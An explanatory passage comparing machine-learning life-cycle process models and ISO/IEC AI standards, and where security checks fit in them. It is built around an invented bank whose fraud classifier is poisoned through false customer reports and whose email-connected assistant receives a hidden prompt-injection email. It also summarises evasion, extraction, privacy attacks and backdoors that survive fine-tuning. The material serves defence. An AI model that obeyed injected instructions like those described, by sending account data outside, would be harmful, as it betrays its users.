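# Process models of the machine-learning life cycle and where security controls belong in them

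## What a life-cycle model describes and what can be attacked

In machine learning, a training algorithm derives a program's behaviour from examples. To recognise fraudulent payments, for instance, a company collects past payments, marks the ones that turned out to be fraud and runs the algorithm on them. The result is a trained model, a file of numbers used to turn the details of a new payment into a score. To build and use such a model, people have to define the problem, gather and label the data, train and test the model, install it, watch how it performs and eventually switch it off.

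A process model is a general description of that work. It sets out the activities a project needs, what each of them produces and how they depend on one another. (In this field "model" can also mean the trained file, but a process model is never that.) CRISP-DM, from the late 1990s, is the best known, and the standards bodies ISO and IEC have since written others for AI. A process model that covers the whole existence of a system is also called a life-cycle model. *Life Cycle Concepts*, by Yokell, Endler and Roedler, follows a 2024 international standard in defining a life cycle as the evolution of a system from conception through retirement. It describes the life-cycle model as a common reference for everyone involved.

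Life-cycle models matter for security because an attacker could interfere with any activity they describe, and somebody could notice the interference there. Specialists disagree about where security checks belong. Some want them in every stage, some attach them to particular assets and threats, some would build them into an organisation's existing processes, and others rely on the few decisions that can stop a project.

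### What learning from data changes

To make a bank's software hold every transfer above 5,000 euros to a new payee, a programmer writes that rule in code. A colleague can read the rule, and it gives the same result each time. A machine-learning system has no such rule to read because it learns its behaviour from data, so anyone who can change the data can change the behaviour without touching the code. *From Pre-labeling to Production* (2025), an account of a public-sector project, argues that nobody can guarantee, or even estimate, a model's accuracy in advance, so a team cannot fix the requirements at the start and test against them once at the end.

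A machine-learning model can also make errors when its code has no bugs. A fraud classifier with a recall of 88% misses 12 of every 100 frauds in normal operation, and an additional miss caused by an attacker looks much like the others.

Work on a model continues after installation. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, written partly at the payments company Worldline, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) point out that customers' habits keep changing, so a fraud detector has to keep adapting. Drift is the general name for a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the right answer, that makes the model less accurate. The usual remedy is to retrain on newer data, so the route by which training data enters stays open for as long as the system runs.

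According to Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, conventional attackers mainly target network endpoints, operating-system flaws and user credentials. Attackers on machine learning can also target the training data, the learned parameters and the inputs to the finished model. The conventional targets remain because a model runs on ordinary servers.

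### A bank with two systems

The example in this section is an invented bank whose first system is a classifier that scores card payments for fraud. The bank retrains it every week on 100,000 records, each holding the details of one payment and a label, "fraud" or "genuine". Many labels come from customer reports, which are customers' answers when the bank asks whether a payment was theirs. An attacker has taken over several accounts, made 200 payments that follow one pattern, and reported them all as genuine in the owners' place. Those payments are now among the 100,000 records, labeled "genuine". The attacker plans to use the same pattern later with stolen cards and larger sums.

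The second system is a support assistant. The bank downloaded a foundation model, which is a model trained on broad data that others adapt to many tasks. It then fine-tuned the model by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset, in this case the bank's past support conversations. The bank has connected the assistant to customer email and account records so that it can look things up and reply. One incoming email contains instructions, invisible to a human reader, to send account details to an outside address.

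### From raw data to a retired model

The classifier's path is easiest to follow using the four stages that *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) uses for safety-critical systems. The first is data management, in which the bank collects payment logs and customer reports, converts them to one format, attaches the labels and looks for gaps. This stage produces a training dataset and a separate verification dataset. Both are artefacts, a term for anything the life cycle produces or consumes. The 200 planted records pass through this stage as ordinary rows.

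In model learning, the team chooses a type of model and a loss function, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this loss. The artefact is a trained model or, if the model performs badly, a report of its shortcomings, which the team uses when it returns to the data.

Model verification tests the trained model on records it has not seen and produces a verification result. Ashmore and colleagues require the verification data to be independent of the training data, which matters for security as well as accuracy. If the bank splits one week's pool of records into training and verification data, false reports end up in both, and a model that has learned the false pattern is scored as correct on it. Even with clean test data, the effect could be hard to see. If the pattern makes up 0.4% of payments,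 a model that errs on every one of them loses at most 0.4 percentage points of overall accuracy, which a team could easily attribute to an unusual week.

In deployment the bank connects the verified model to its payment system, monitors it and updates it. The artefact is a running system and the records it generates, from which the bank prepares next week's training data.

Ashmore and colleagues stop at the deployed system. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2024), which covers systems in general, goes further and lists the stages as concept, development, production, utilisation, support and retirement. A bank that retrains weekly retires about fifty classifiers a year, and each leaves an archived model file and a copy of its data unless somebody deletes them. Keeping an old version gives the bank something to fall back on if it finds that this week's is poisoned, but the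 file also retains whatever the model learned about customers.

The assistant's life cycle was less straightforward. Its provider (the organisation that supplies a model) gathered the data and did most of the training. The bank, as the deployer (the organisation that uses the model), received a finished file and has little evidence of its provenance (the record of where an artefact came from and what was done to it).

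### Stage, process, control and gate

A stage, such as data preparation, is a group of activities with a rough place in time. Stages often overlap, as Yokell and colleagues note. For example, the bank prepares next week's data while this week's classifier is in use.

In ISO usage, a process is a set of activities with a stated purpose and outcome, and it may run in several stages at once. At the bank, for example, risk management covers the choice of a foundation model to download, the review of the assistant's test results, and later the complaints from customers who use it. Forsberg, Turner and Adcock, in *Generic Life Cycle Model*, also warn against assigning process activities to single stages. A diagram that puts "security" in one box therefore doesn't show whether its designer means a stage or a process.

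Controls are technical or organisational measures that prevent, detect or limit harm. For example, the bank might accept no more than three reports a week from any one account into its training data. ERA's *Control*, an entry in the glossary of the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces the definition in the ISO standard on risk management, which includes a note that a control may not always have the effect people intend or assume. If the attacker holds 200 accounts and sends one report from each, the limit blocks none of those reports.

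A gate is a decision point that a project may not pass until it meets stated criteria. Forsberg and colleagues place gates at the ends of stages, where the people responsible decide whether to go on, stay in the stage, stop or change the scope. At the bank, the new classifier could replace the old one only if it caught at least 85% of the frauds in the verification data and the head of fraud operations signed off. With weekly retraining, that means about fifty sign-offs a year, and the later ones may not get a careful review.

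### Five attacks and their timing

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, sorts attacks partly by whether the attacker acts while a model is in training or once it is in use. The damage may appear later than the attack, and the interval between them determines which checks can still help.

Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The attacker acts before training, and the damage appears when the finished model is used, sometimes only on one particular kind of input. The amount of data needed depends on the attacker's aim. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, reports an experiment on insurance claims in which flipping 5% of the labels cut fraud recall from 88% to 47%. At the bank, 5% would be 5,000 records, 25 times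 the 200 the attacker has planted, and any routine test would reveal a drop that large. The bank's attacker has a narrower goal. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on a subpopulation, a group of similar records, where the number of poisoned samples needed grows with the size of the group rather than the whole dataset. If only 400 of the week's records fit the chosen pattern, the attacker's 200 make up half of them.

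Researchers disagree about whether fraudsters could do this in practice. Lunghi and colleagues think poisoning a fraud detector is very hard, because outsiders generally cannot reach the training set and because payment systems process so many transactions that even a large group of fraudsters would struggle to inject enough. They regard evasion as the main danger. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) tested a poisoning attack on two real bank datasets and found that it worked even when the attacker knew very little about the target system. This laboratory result doesn't prove that criminals do the same, but it weakens the argument from volume, which is strongest for an attacker who wants to damage the whole model. Customer reports also give the bank's attacker a way to poison the model without access to the training set.

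Poisoning has happened outside the laboratory. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after Twitter users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails in attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Vassilev and colleagues observe that these attackers relied on continuous updating, and also describe detectors in industrial plants that operators retrain on operating data to keep up with drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of a faulty sensor during retraining can train the detector to ignore a later, real attack.

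The interval can be even longer for a downloaded model. An attacker may have poisoned the foundation model before the bank had heard of it, and researchers have found that hidden behaviour planted this way can survive a customer's fine-tuning.

In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that makes a finished model give a wrong answer. The damage follows almost at once, on that same input. In the second half of 2020 the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face-recognition checks, some with masks, others with deepfakes or pictures of other people. If the bank's model misses a fraudulent payment and the cardholder does not report it in time, the payment enters the next weekly training set labelled "genuine", so a successful evasion can also poison the training data.

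Extraction means stealing a model or copying its behaviour by querying it. To copy a model, the attacker sends it many inputs, collects the answers and trains a substitute on them. The querying takes place while the model is in use, but the damage appears later and often elsewhere, in a rival's product or in an evasion attack practised on the copy. Lunghi and colleagues describe a related but cruder attack, in which fraudsters make test payments with stolen cards to learn what the classifier lets through. The bank would see some blocked cards, which is routine.

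Privacy attacks use a model to find out who or what was in its training data. Training makes a model's error small on the records it has seen, so in one common technique the attacker concludes that a person's record was in the training set if the model's error on it falls below a threshold. The attack takes place while the model is in use, or on a model file that leaked after the model was retired, and it harms the person in the data, perhaps years after the training that made it possible. The bank's assistant is exposed to these attacks because it was fine-tuned on real customers' conversations.

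In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. The damage appears when the model reads the text, which may be seconds or months after the attacker placed it. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. Researchers have shown that an attacker could make a model built into an email program forward messages to the attacker's inbox and send the malicious email on to the user's contacts. Inspecting the bank's training data would not reveal the email in its queue, because the email was never part of that data.

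The bank could intervene at several points. Its fraud team could question the 200 reports as they arrive, its data scientists could examine the records before training, a manager could refuse the new classifier, or an analyst could notice the odd payments afterwards. For the assistant, the mail filter could catch the hidden text, the engineers could prevent the assistant from writing to outside addresses, and the provider could have made the model harder to mislead. All of these controls cost money, and some come too late for some attacks. Who should check, and at which point?

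## CRISP-DM and the models built on it

A team looking for a ready-made process model would probably turn to CRISP-DM, the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining. It came far ahead of its rivals in a 2020 reader poll described in Data Science PM's *What is the Data Science Process?*. Data mining is the search for useful patterns in data that an organisation has collected.

The official guide, *CRISP-DM 1.0* (Chapman, Clinton and colleagues, 2000), traces CRISP-DM to three companies in late 1996. The carmaker Daimler-Benz was already mining its own business data, the software firm ISL (later SPSS) sold a data-mining program, and NCR advised the buyers of its data warehouses. Each had worked out its methods by trial and error. They wanted a free public standard that would spare newcomers the same trouble and persuade customers that the field was mature. A year later they had formed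 a consortium, which included the Dutch insurer OHRA, and obtained funding from the European Commission. They held a workshop in Amsterdam that drew twice as many people as expected, ran trials at Mercedes-Benz and OHRA, and published version 1.0 in August 2000.

Many of the guide's examples are analyses for a client, such as predicting which customers will leave or how much a catalogue customer will buy. Chapman and colleagues allow for models that run live inside a business but also accept a written report as a complete deployment. Outsiders have little reason to attack a report, which may be why Chapman and colleagues wrote so little about attackers.

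### Six phases and four levels

Chapman and colleagues divide a project into six phases and 24 generic tasks, each with named outputs.

| Phase | Generic tasks | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Business understanding | Determine business objectives; assess situation; determine data mining goals; produce project plan | Success criteria; requirements, assumptions and constraints; risks; project plan |
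| Data understanding | Collect initial data; describe data; explore data; verify data quality | A report from each task |
| Data preparation | Select, clean, construct, integrate and format data | The dataset for modelling, with a description |
| Modelling | Select technique; generate test design; build model; assess model | Test design; trained models and their settings; assessment |
| Evaluation | Evaluate results; review process; determine next steps | Approved models; process review; decision |
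| Deployment | Plan deployment; plan monitoring and maintenance; produce final report; review project | Deployment plan; monitoring and maintenance plan; final report; lessons learned |

In business understanding, the bank would turn the aim of losing less money to card fraud into a technical goal, such as a classifier that catches at least 85% of frauds. In data understanding, the analysts would load some payments, count the records and fields, plot the distributions and look for gaps. They would then prepare the data by joining the customer reports to the payment logs and calculating new fields, perhaps the number of payments a card has made in the past hour. Chapman and colleagues cite a common estimate that data preparation takes 50 to 70% of a project's time and effort, and deployment 5 to 10%.

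Testing takes place in two phases. In modelling, the data mining engineer measures each model against technical criteria. In evaluation, the project team checks whether the best model meets the business objective, reviews how it was built, and decides whether to deploy it, do more work or start a new project.

Phases and generic tasks are the top two of four levels of detail. The third level, the specialised task, describes how to carry out a generic task in a particular situation. The fourth, the process instance, is a record of what one team did. For the bank, "data preparation" is a phase, "clean data" is a generic task, "clean customer reports for a fraud classifier" is a specialised task, and the log of last week's cleaning is part of a process instance. Chapman and colleagues want the generic tasks to be complete, so that they cover every data mining application, and stable, so that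 they still fit when new techniques appear.

The order of the phases is not rigid. Analysts go back to data preparation if they find during modelling that their technique cannot handle missing values, and a deployed model can raise new business questions that start the whole cycle again. Chapman and colleagues chose not to draw every possible route because the result would be too complex. This makes it harder to place a check. For example, the bank's analysts might confirm at the start that they may use payment amounts and times, then go back halfway through modelling to add customers' locations. The process model has no arrow back to a step where they would check whether they may use the new field.

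### Where security appears

Security comes up in "Assess situation", the second task of the first phase, whose outputs include a list of the project's requirements. Chapman and colleagues tell the analyst to include "security as well as legal issues" in this list, alongside the schedule and the quality of the results, and to "make sure that you are allowed to use the data". They don't explain what a security requirement might contain or name a later task that tests whether the project has met it.

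The guide's second half, a set of detailed checklists, has a little more on security. Its list of requirements adds privacy and legal restrictions to security. Under constraints, Chapman and colleagues mention legal or ethical limits on using the data or the solution. They also advise the analyst to check access rights, such as whether a data source needs a password, because a password might keep the analyst out.

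Permission comes up again in the evaluation phase, when the team reviews the process and checks whether it used only the attributes it was allowed to use. This check would catch the bank's late addition of location data, but only after the analysts had trained a model on it.

For deployment, the checklist covers what could change in the model's environment, how the team will monitor accuracy, and when the business should stop using the model. Those items address drift well, and a team that worked through them would also have somewhere to record a suspected attack. But the output is a plan, and CRISP-DM has no task for carrying it out. Chapman and colleagues note that the customer, rather than the analyst, often deploys the model.

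The CRISP-DM guide's list of risks covers a competitor who gets better results first, a department that runs out of funding, and data of poor quality or coverage. None of these risks involves someone who wants the model to be wrong. An appendix describes a bank that uses age, income and other details to sort credit applicants into good and bad risks. Applicants have a motive to overstate their income, but the example doesn't mention it.

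CRISP-DM has decision points that could serve as security gates. The project plan should include a review at the end of each phase, and the evaluation phase ends with a written decision and the reasons for it. A project that made a security requirement one of its success criteria in the first phase could reject a model in the fifth for failing to meet it. Otherwise, reviewers would compare the model only with business targets.

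### Why "Verify data quality" misses the planted records

The task that looks most like a defence against poisoning is "Verify data quality", the last task in the data understanding phase. Chapman and colleagues ask whether the data is complete, whether it contains errors and how common they are, and whether values are missing. Their checklist covers blank fields, inconsistent spelling, implausible values and combinations of values that conflict with common sense, such as teenagers with high incomes.

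The bank's 200 planted records pass all of these checks. Each describes a real payment, with a valid card number, a sensible amount and a correctly spelled label. Only the label is false, and the bank has no better source to check it against.

Even if an analyst found that 200 labels were wrong, the data quality report would show an error rate of 0.2%, which most teams would consider excellent. Forgetful customers could easily cause as many mistakes, but if those were scattered at random over the 100,000 records, about one would fall among the 400 payments that fit the attacker's pattern. The attacker has put all 200 there, and the overall error rate hides this.

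Two other items in the guide come closer. "Explore data" includes looking at the properties of significant sub-populations, and the quality checklist includes looking for deviations. If the pattern normally accounts for 200 payments a week and now accounts for 400, a careful analyst might notice. Under the checklist, the analyst then decides whether the deviation is noise or an interesting phenomenon. The checklist doesn't mention that someone may have caused it deliberately, and an analyst who settled on "interesting phenomenon" might keep the records as a newly popular kind of purchase.

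A security check on the same data would start with who can write to it. The bank could ask which device sent each customer report, whether the cardholder had used that device before, and who would gain if the classifier learned to pass these payments. The answers could go in CRISP-DM's initial data collection report, which records how the team acquired each dataset. However, an entry such as "customer reports, from the mobile app" would describe the whole file, and the bank needs to know where each record came from.

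### Later models and the work after deployment

Critics of CRISP-DM have mostly objected that it stops too early. Microsoft's *Getting AI/ML and DevOps working better together* makes this objection to both CRISP-DM and Microsoft's own Team Data Science Process (TDSP). It argues that neither concentrates on how a model is released, and that data scientists following them have little contact with the operations staff who keep software running.

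TDSP dates from September 2016, according to *The Microsoft Team Data Science Process (TDSP)* by Gao, Guo and colleagues. Microsoft designed it to standardise how teams organise their projects, with common folders, document templates and version control. Teams can combine it with CRISP-DM. Its five stages are business understanding, data acquisition and understanding, modelling, deployment, and customer acceptance. In the last stage, the customer confirms that the system meets its needs, is accurate enough, can be deployed and has finished documentation, according to Microsoft's *Customer acceptance stage of the Team Data Science Process lifecycle*. The team then writes an exit report and hands the system to whoever will run it. Microsoft's *The Team Data Science Process lifecycle* gives the aim as "a clear engagement endpoint".

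That suits a consultancy, because its contract has to end. But the people who know the bank's classifier best leave just as fraudsters start to probe it, and the customer's list of checks includes none for attacks.

TDSP covers security under job roles. In Microsoft's *Roles and tasks in the Team Data Science Process*, the group manager sets the security policy for the organisation's account, and team and project leads decide who gets which permissions. These controls help keep unauthorised people away from the project's code and shared files, but the bank's attacker doesn't need access to either.

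TDSP also has a gate at the end of its data stage. Microsoft's *Data acquisition and understanding stage of the Team Data Science Process lifecycle* calls it a checkpoint decision, at which the team may go on, collect more data or abandon the project, depending on whether the expected value justifies the work. A bank could add a question about who can alter the data. In the same stage, the team designs the pipeline that will later retrain the model on new data, so the people at the checkpoint could examine the route an attacker would use to tamper with that data.

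*Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi, Begel and colleagues, 2019) describes how Microsoft's product teams worked. The researchers interviewed 14 people, largely in senior roles, then sent a questionnaire to 4,195 members of internal mailing lists, of whom 551 replied. They divided the work into nine stages: model requirements, data collection, data cleaning, data labelling, feature engineering (choosing and calculating the fields a model will use), training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. A team may return to any earlier stage from evaluation or monitoring.

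Monitoring thus becomes a separate stage, and so does labelling, for which CRISP-DM has no task. A labelling stage helps the bank, whose labels the attacker falsified, because the bank can make someone responsible for it. Some Microsoft teams also kept records that would be useful after an attack. One respondent described tagging every model with the data used to train it, and every dataset with its origin and the version of the code that extracted it. If the bank discovered the false reports two months late, it could use such tags to identify the classifiers trained on those reports.

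The teams kept these tags to match datasets to models and to share data, and Amershi and colleagues present them as good data management. Security is not one of their nine stages, and they put Microsoft's principles on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics beyond the scope of their paper. They also propose scoring a team's maturity at each stage by whether it has defined goals, works consistently, documents and automates the activity, measures the results and keeps improving. A labelling team could get the highest score without considering that someone might deliberately give it false information.

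### Naming the risks of each task

In *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (2020), Studer, Bui and colleagues aim to correct two faults in CRISP-DM. Several of them worked at Mercedes-Benz, where the CRISP-DM consortium had run some of its first trials. They find that CRISP-DM doesn't cover models that make decisions in real time over a long period. They are more concerned that it gives no guidance on quality assurance, the methods a team uses to check that it has done each task well.

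Studer et al. propose CRISP-ML(Q), a process model that, like CRISP-DM, has six stages. They merge business and data understanding, because in their experience the available data often changes the objective, and they add monitoring and maintenance as the last stage. For every task in each stage, the team writes down the requirements and constraints, lists what could go wrong, and decides whether it can accept each risk. If it can't, it chooses a method to reduce that risk and then reassesses it.

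Studer and colleagues propose checking incoming data against a schema, a written statement of the values, formats and number of missing values that the team expects. The system sets aside any record that breaks the schema. This check addresses the risk that poor data will make the model worse, but an attacker can plant records that satisfy any reasonable schema. Schemas also need upkeep because the structure of the data can change many times a day, as Amershi and colleagues report.

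Another of their methods would work better against this attacker, although they propose it to make a model's test reliable. They recommend that separate teams collect the training data and the test data, using separate procedures. Suppose a second team at the bank picked 10,000 of the week's payments at random and called the cardholders. The sample would include about 20 of the attacker's 200 payments, and the real owners would deny having made them. With 1,000 calls, it would include about two. The bank would have to decide how many calls it could afford each week, and whether two denials would be enough for anyone to notice a pattern.

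Monitoring in this process model means comparing new inputs and predictions with those from training, and retraining when they differ too much. Studer and colleagues list three causes of declining performance: the world changes, sensors and other hardware wear out, or a software update alters the data, for instance by switching a unit of measurement. None of these involves an attacker. A fraudster evading a classifier tries to make stolen-card payments look ordinary, so the input statistics may hardly change.

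They also want every retrained model to be evaluated again and compared with earlier versions. This helps against accidents, but it can mislead a team whose data is poisoned. If last week's classifier would have blocked the attacker's payments, those blocks count as 200 mistakes when it is tested on this week's poisoned labels. The newly poisoned classifier avoids those mistakes, so it appears to be an improvement. Keeping a previous version as a fallback, as they advise, helps only once the team knows which version is safe.

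Studer and colleagues mention attackers once, when they warn that a model may fail on noisy, wrong or deliberately adversarial input and suggest testing it with falsified data. Such testing is relevant to evasion attacks, but random noise only shows how a model copes with accidental errors, not with the inputs an attacker would search for because the model handles them worst. They leave legal questions and safety-critical systems out of scope, and limit the routine to risks that threaten the success and efficiency of the application.

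Even so, the routine regularly prompts a team to consider attacks. When the bank's analysts list what could go wrong with customer reports, one of them may write "a fraudster answers for the customer". They would then have to accept that risk openly or find a method to counter it. CRISP-DM has a single list of risks, drawn up for the whole project at the start, so a team using it is less likely to identify such a specific risk.

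### Can a team add what is missing?

Defenders of CRISP-DM can answer that its makers meant users to adapt it before using it. Chapman and colleagues tell users to analyse the context, remove what doesn't apply, add what the context needs, make the general descriptions concrete and, if it helps, rename them. A team may do this for one project or write up a specialised process model for similar future projects.

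Studer and colleagues mention versions of CRISP-DM for medical data that arrives over time, for health care in general and for evidence mining. *Deployment & lifecycle maintenance*, from New Zealand's health service, Te Whatu Ora, adds questions to the CRISP-DM cycle about algorithms in use: who is responsible for oversight, how staff will monitor drift, and whether people still use the model for its original purpose. So the criticism that CRISP-DM stops too early is fair for the generic text but less so for the adapted versions.

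The same answer works only in part for attackers. A bank can write a specialised version of "Verify data quality" that requires it to confirm a sample of customer reports by telephone. But some controls have to run every day, such as blocking an account that sends suspicious reports. The nearest generic task for these is "Plan monitoring and maintenance", and the bank would have to invent the daily work and decide who does it. Chapman and colleagues also intended their generic tasks to cover every application, so it is harder to excuse a gap at that level as a detail for others to fill in.

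Specialising also depends on somebody knowing what to add. The guide lists four aspects of a project's context to consider: the application domain, the type of problem, the technical difficulties, and the tools and techniques. It does not list exposure to attack. A fraud team would consider attacks anyway because it deals with fraud every day, but a team at the same bank building a model to forecast how much cash the cash machines need might follow all the instructions without ever asking who could tamper with the figures.

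## The ISO/IEC standards for AI concepts, pipelines and processes

Each team has to adapt CRISP-DM's general text for itself, and two teams rarely end up with the same terms or the same list of tasks. This is a problem for the bank, which gets its foundation model from one company, may hire another to test it, and has to explain the result to a regulator. In 2022 and 2023, ISO and IEC published three standards that all these parties could share, written by their joint subcommittee on artificial intelligence, SC 42. Practitioners refer to the standards by number.

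ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines terms and gives an example of the stages an AI system passes through. ISO/IEC 23053, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2022), describes the components of a machine-learning system and the pipeline, or sequence of steps, that leads from data to a working model. ISO/IEC 5338, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), describes the life cycle processes, using terms from the other two standards.

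For the bank's weekly test of a new fraud classifier, a data scientist could look up "test data" in ISO/IEC 22989, then turn to 23053, which lists testing as the fourth step of the pipeline and includes a catalogue of metrics. A manager would use 5338, where testing is a process that somebody has to plan, staff and carry out. The bank already has this process for its ordinary software.

The bank is free to ignore all three because ISO standards are voluntary. However, Standards Australia (2023) adopted 23053 word for word, and the European Committee for Standardization (CEN, 2023) did the same with both 23053 and the vocabulary standard, 22989. CEN's members in 34 countries then had to adopt both as national standards by the end of 2023 and withdraw any national standards that conflicted. Price may matter more to a small team. ISO/IEC 22989 and CRISP-DM are free, but the 39-page ISO/IEC 5338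 costs 181 Swiss francs.

### The vocabulary in 22989

ISO/IEC define "ground truth" as the value of the target variable for an item of labelled data, and add that the label need not match the real-world value. By this definition, "genuine" is the ground truth for the attacker's 200 payments in the bank's poisoned data, although that label is false. If a supplier reports 99% accuracy against ground truth, the bank knows only that the model's outputs match 99% of the labels.

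The closest thing to a check for planted records is "data quality checking", in which a team examines data for completeness, bias and other factors that affect its usefulness. This description is broad enough to include tampering, but its wording would not lead a team to think of it.

"Validation" is harder because the standards use the word in three ways. Teams use validation data to compare candidate models, and must keep it separate from the test data they use to assess the final model. Validation as a process means checking that a system serves its intended purpose. Continuous validation means repeated testing after deployment. A supplier who writes "we validated the assistant" could mean any of these, and the bank should ask which.

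The committee's example life cycle has eight stages: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement. An annex matches these stages to the OECD's AI life cycle. The example adds most to CRISP-DM at the end of the life cycle, where CRISP-DM has only a monitoring plan and a final report.

ISO/IEC 22989 covers security only briefly. Its introduction lists security among the properties a buyer might use to compare AI products. The later discussion of trustworthiness has headings for robustness, reliability, resilience, controllability, explainability, predictability, transparency, and bias and fairness, but none for security.

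### The six steps of the 23053 pipeline

The pipeline begins with data acquisition, when the bank's team gathers the week's payment logs and customer reports. The attacker's 200 reports enter at this stage. In data preparation, the team puts the records into one format and handles missing values, for instance by imputation, which replaces them with estimates.

In the next step, modelling, the team picks an algorithm and an optimisation method, then trains the model, using that method to adjust the model and reduce its errors. Much of 23053 is background for this step, covering decision trees, several types of neural network, and optimisation methods such as gradient descent.

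In verification and validation, the team tests the trained model. The metrics in ISO/IEC 23053 include precision (the share of flagged payments that really are fraud), recall (the share of frauds that the model flags), accuracy, and the Matthews correlation coefficient, a single score calculated from the numbers of true and false positives and negatives. All of them compare the model's answers with the labels, so none would expose the planted records.

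The last two steps are model deployment, in which the bank connects the classifier to its payment system, and operation, in which the classifier scores live payments.

No step comes before data acquisition, so the pipeline has no place for deciding what problem to solve or whether machine learning is a sensible way to solve it. CRISP-DM spends a whole phase on this. The pipeline also starts from data, while the bank's assistant started from a finished file that another company had trained. The committee covers transfer learning, the reuse of what a model learned on one task for another, but in a chapter on learning approaches and not as a step. (ISO and IEC have since worked on amendments to 22989 and 23053 for generative AI.)

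The pipeline in 23053 ends with operation. Continuous validation, re-evaluation and retirement are all stages in 22989, but none has its own step in 23053. A team that treated the pipeline as a complete life cycle would have no step for deciding what to do with old models and old customer data. ISO/IEC 8183, a companion standard on data (ISO/IEC, 2024), covers that decision in detail and distinguishes data decommissioning from system decommissioning. Data decommissioning is the deletion, archiving or reuse of the data. System decommissioning is the disposal of the system, whatever happens to the data, so the bank could scrap the classifier and still hold every record used to train it.

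None of the six steps is a risk assessment or an approval. An annex contains examples of data flows and three sample statements on data use. The bank could write a similar statement to record that it may train on payment amounts but not on customers' locations.

The committee wanted a common way to describe machine-learning systems that other standards could build on. A pipeline of technical steps is enough for that purpose, so not all these omissions are mistakes. They do harm only when an organisation uses the pipeline as its plan for the whole project.

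### How 5338 extends two older standards

ISO, IEC and the engineering association IEEE already had two general standards for life-cycle processes, 15288 for systems of any kind and 12207 for software. *DIP-AI* (2025), a framework for selecting AI projects, uses 12207 and 5338 together to define requirements for AI systems and describes the three standards as complementary.

ISO/IEC 5338 extends the existing life cycle instead of defining a separate one for AI, on the grounds that an AI system usually includes conventional components too. The bank's fraud system, for example, consists of a trained model, a payment database and a lot of ordinary code, and the bank can keep using 15288 and 12207 unchanged for the database and the code.

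Rob van der Veer, the lead author of 5338, gave a blunter reason in *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls* (2024), a presentation to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. He argued that AI systems built by data scientists "in the lab" often lack tests, documentation and security, citing a benchmark by the consultancy where he works. The consultancy sells assessments based on 5338, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. The case for building security into an organisation's ordinary processes starts from the same complaint.

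ISO/IEC 5338 has 33 processes, of three types. Generic processes are identical to those in 15288 and 12207. Modified processes keep the purpose of the original and add a passage on "AI-specific particularities". The three AI-specific processes (knowledge acquisition, AI data engineering and continuous validation) have no direct counterpart in the older standards.

ISO/IEC 5338 has no points of attention for AI in at least two processes, life cycle model management and infrastructure management, for which it only refers the reader to 15288 and 12207. Van der Veer's later article, *ISO 5338 AI systems standard* (2024), therefore overstates the changes a little when it says that every process has them. Infrastructure includes the computers on which the bank stores its payment records and trains its models, so the bank would protect them under its ordinary rules, and 5338 would not prompt it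 to treat them differently.

The processes fall into four groups, which 5338 takes from 15288. *The challenges for Systems Engineers of non-classical quantum technologies* (2017), a guide to engineering quantum devices, describes the first group as concerned with acquisition, the second with responsibilities and resources, the third with planning and decisions, and the fourth with the engineering.

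The two agreement processes, acquisition and supply, cover dealings between a buyer and a supplier. In their AI notes on supply, ISO/IEC advise the supplier to negotiate monitoring, or even intervention, while the system is in use, because its performance can vary with the data it receives. Microsoft's TDSP has no equivalent note and ends when the customer accepts the system.

Six organisational project-enabling processes provide what projects need, such as staff, infrastructure and quality rules. The committee advises organisations to manage datasets and data-preparation scripts like any other part of the system, and to document experiments so that nobody repeats them. Eight technical management processes cover planning, decisions, risk, records and similar matters. The committee warns planners that model building is even harder to predict than ordinary software development.

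The remaining 17 are technical processes, from analysing the business problem to disposing of the system, and include all three AI-specific processes.

Knowledge acquisition means finding and refining knowledge and converting it into a form that a knowledge-based system can use. It matters most for what the committee calls heuristic models, in which people write the knowledge into the program. The bank would be doing knowledge acquisition if it interviewed its fraud investigators and turned their rules of thumb into a scoring program. AI data engineering covers gathering, labelling and preparing data, and van der Veer adds data quality and data lineage, a record of how data moved and changed. The text on AI data engineering is among the longest in 5338, at about three pages. Continuous validation tests a model after deployment.

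### Where the steps of model building go

ISO/IEC assign each step in building a machine-learning model to a process. At the bank, the target of catching at least 85% of frauds belongs to the system requirements definition process. Collecting and preparing the week's 100,000 records belong to AI data engineering. Training the first classifier is part of the implementation process, and later retraining is part of the maintenance process. Testing before release is verification, the release is the transition process, and testing the classifier in use is continuous validation.

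Van der Veer explains that model engineering fits into the existing implementation process, in which programmers write code, so there is no separate "training process". An organisation that already has rules for implementation, such as who may change what and who reviews it, can therefore extend them to data scientists instead of inventing new ones. But data scientists who don't think of themselves as implementing software may not notice that the rules apply to them.

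The list for heuristic models is nearly the same, with knowledge acquisition in place of AI data engineering. It ends at deployment and includes no process for testing a heuristic model in use.

The committee also states that it prescribes no particular life cycle. Stages can repeat, and a team that finds a problem in verification can go back to design. Some processes also appear in more than one stage. On van der Veer's slides, the definition of stakeholder needs is part of both inception and re-evaluation, and validation is also part of two stages.

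The bank could therefore keep CRISP-DM's phases, or its own, and run the processes of 5338 inside them. But 5338 has no fixed gates. The committee notes only that stages can have entry and exit criteria, which depend on the system. If the bank wants someone to inspect the customer reports before each training run, it has to write that criterion itself.

### Continuous validation without continuous learning

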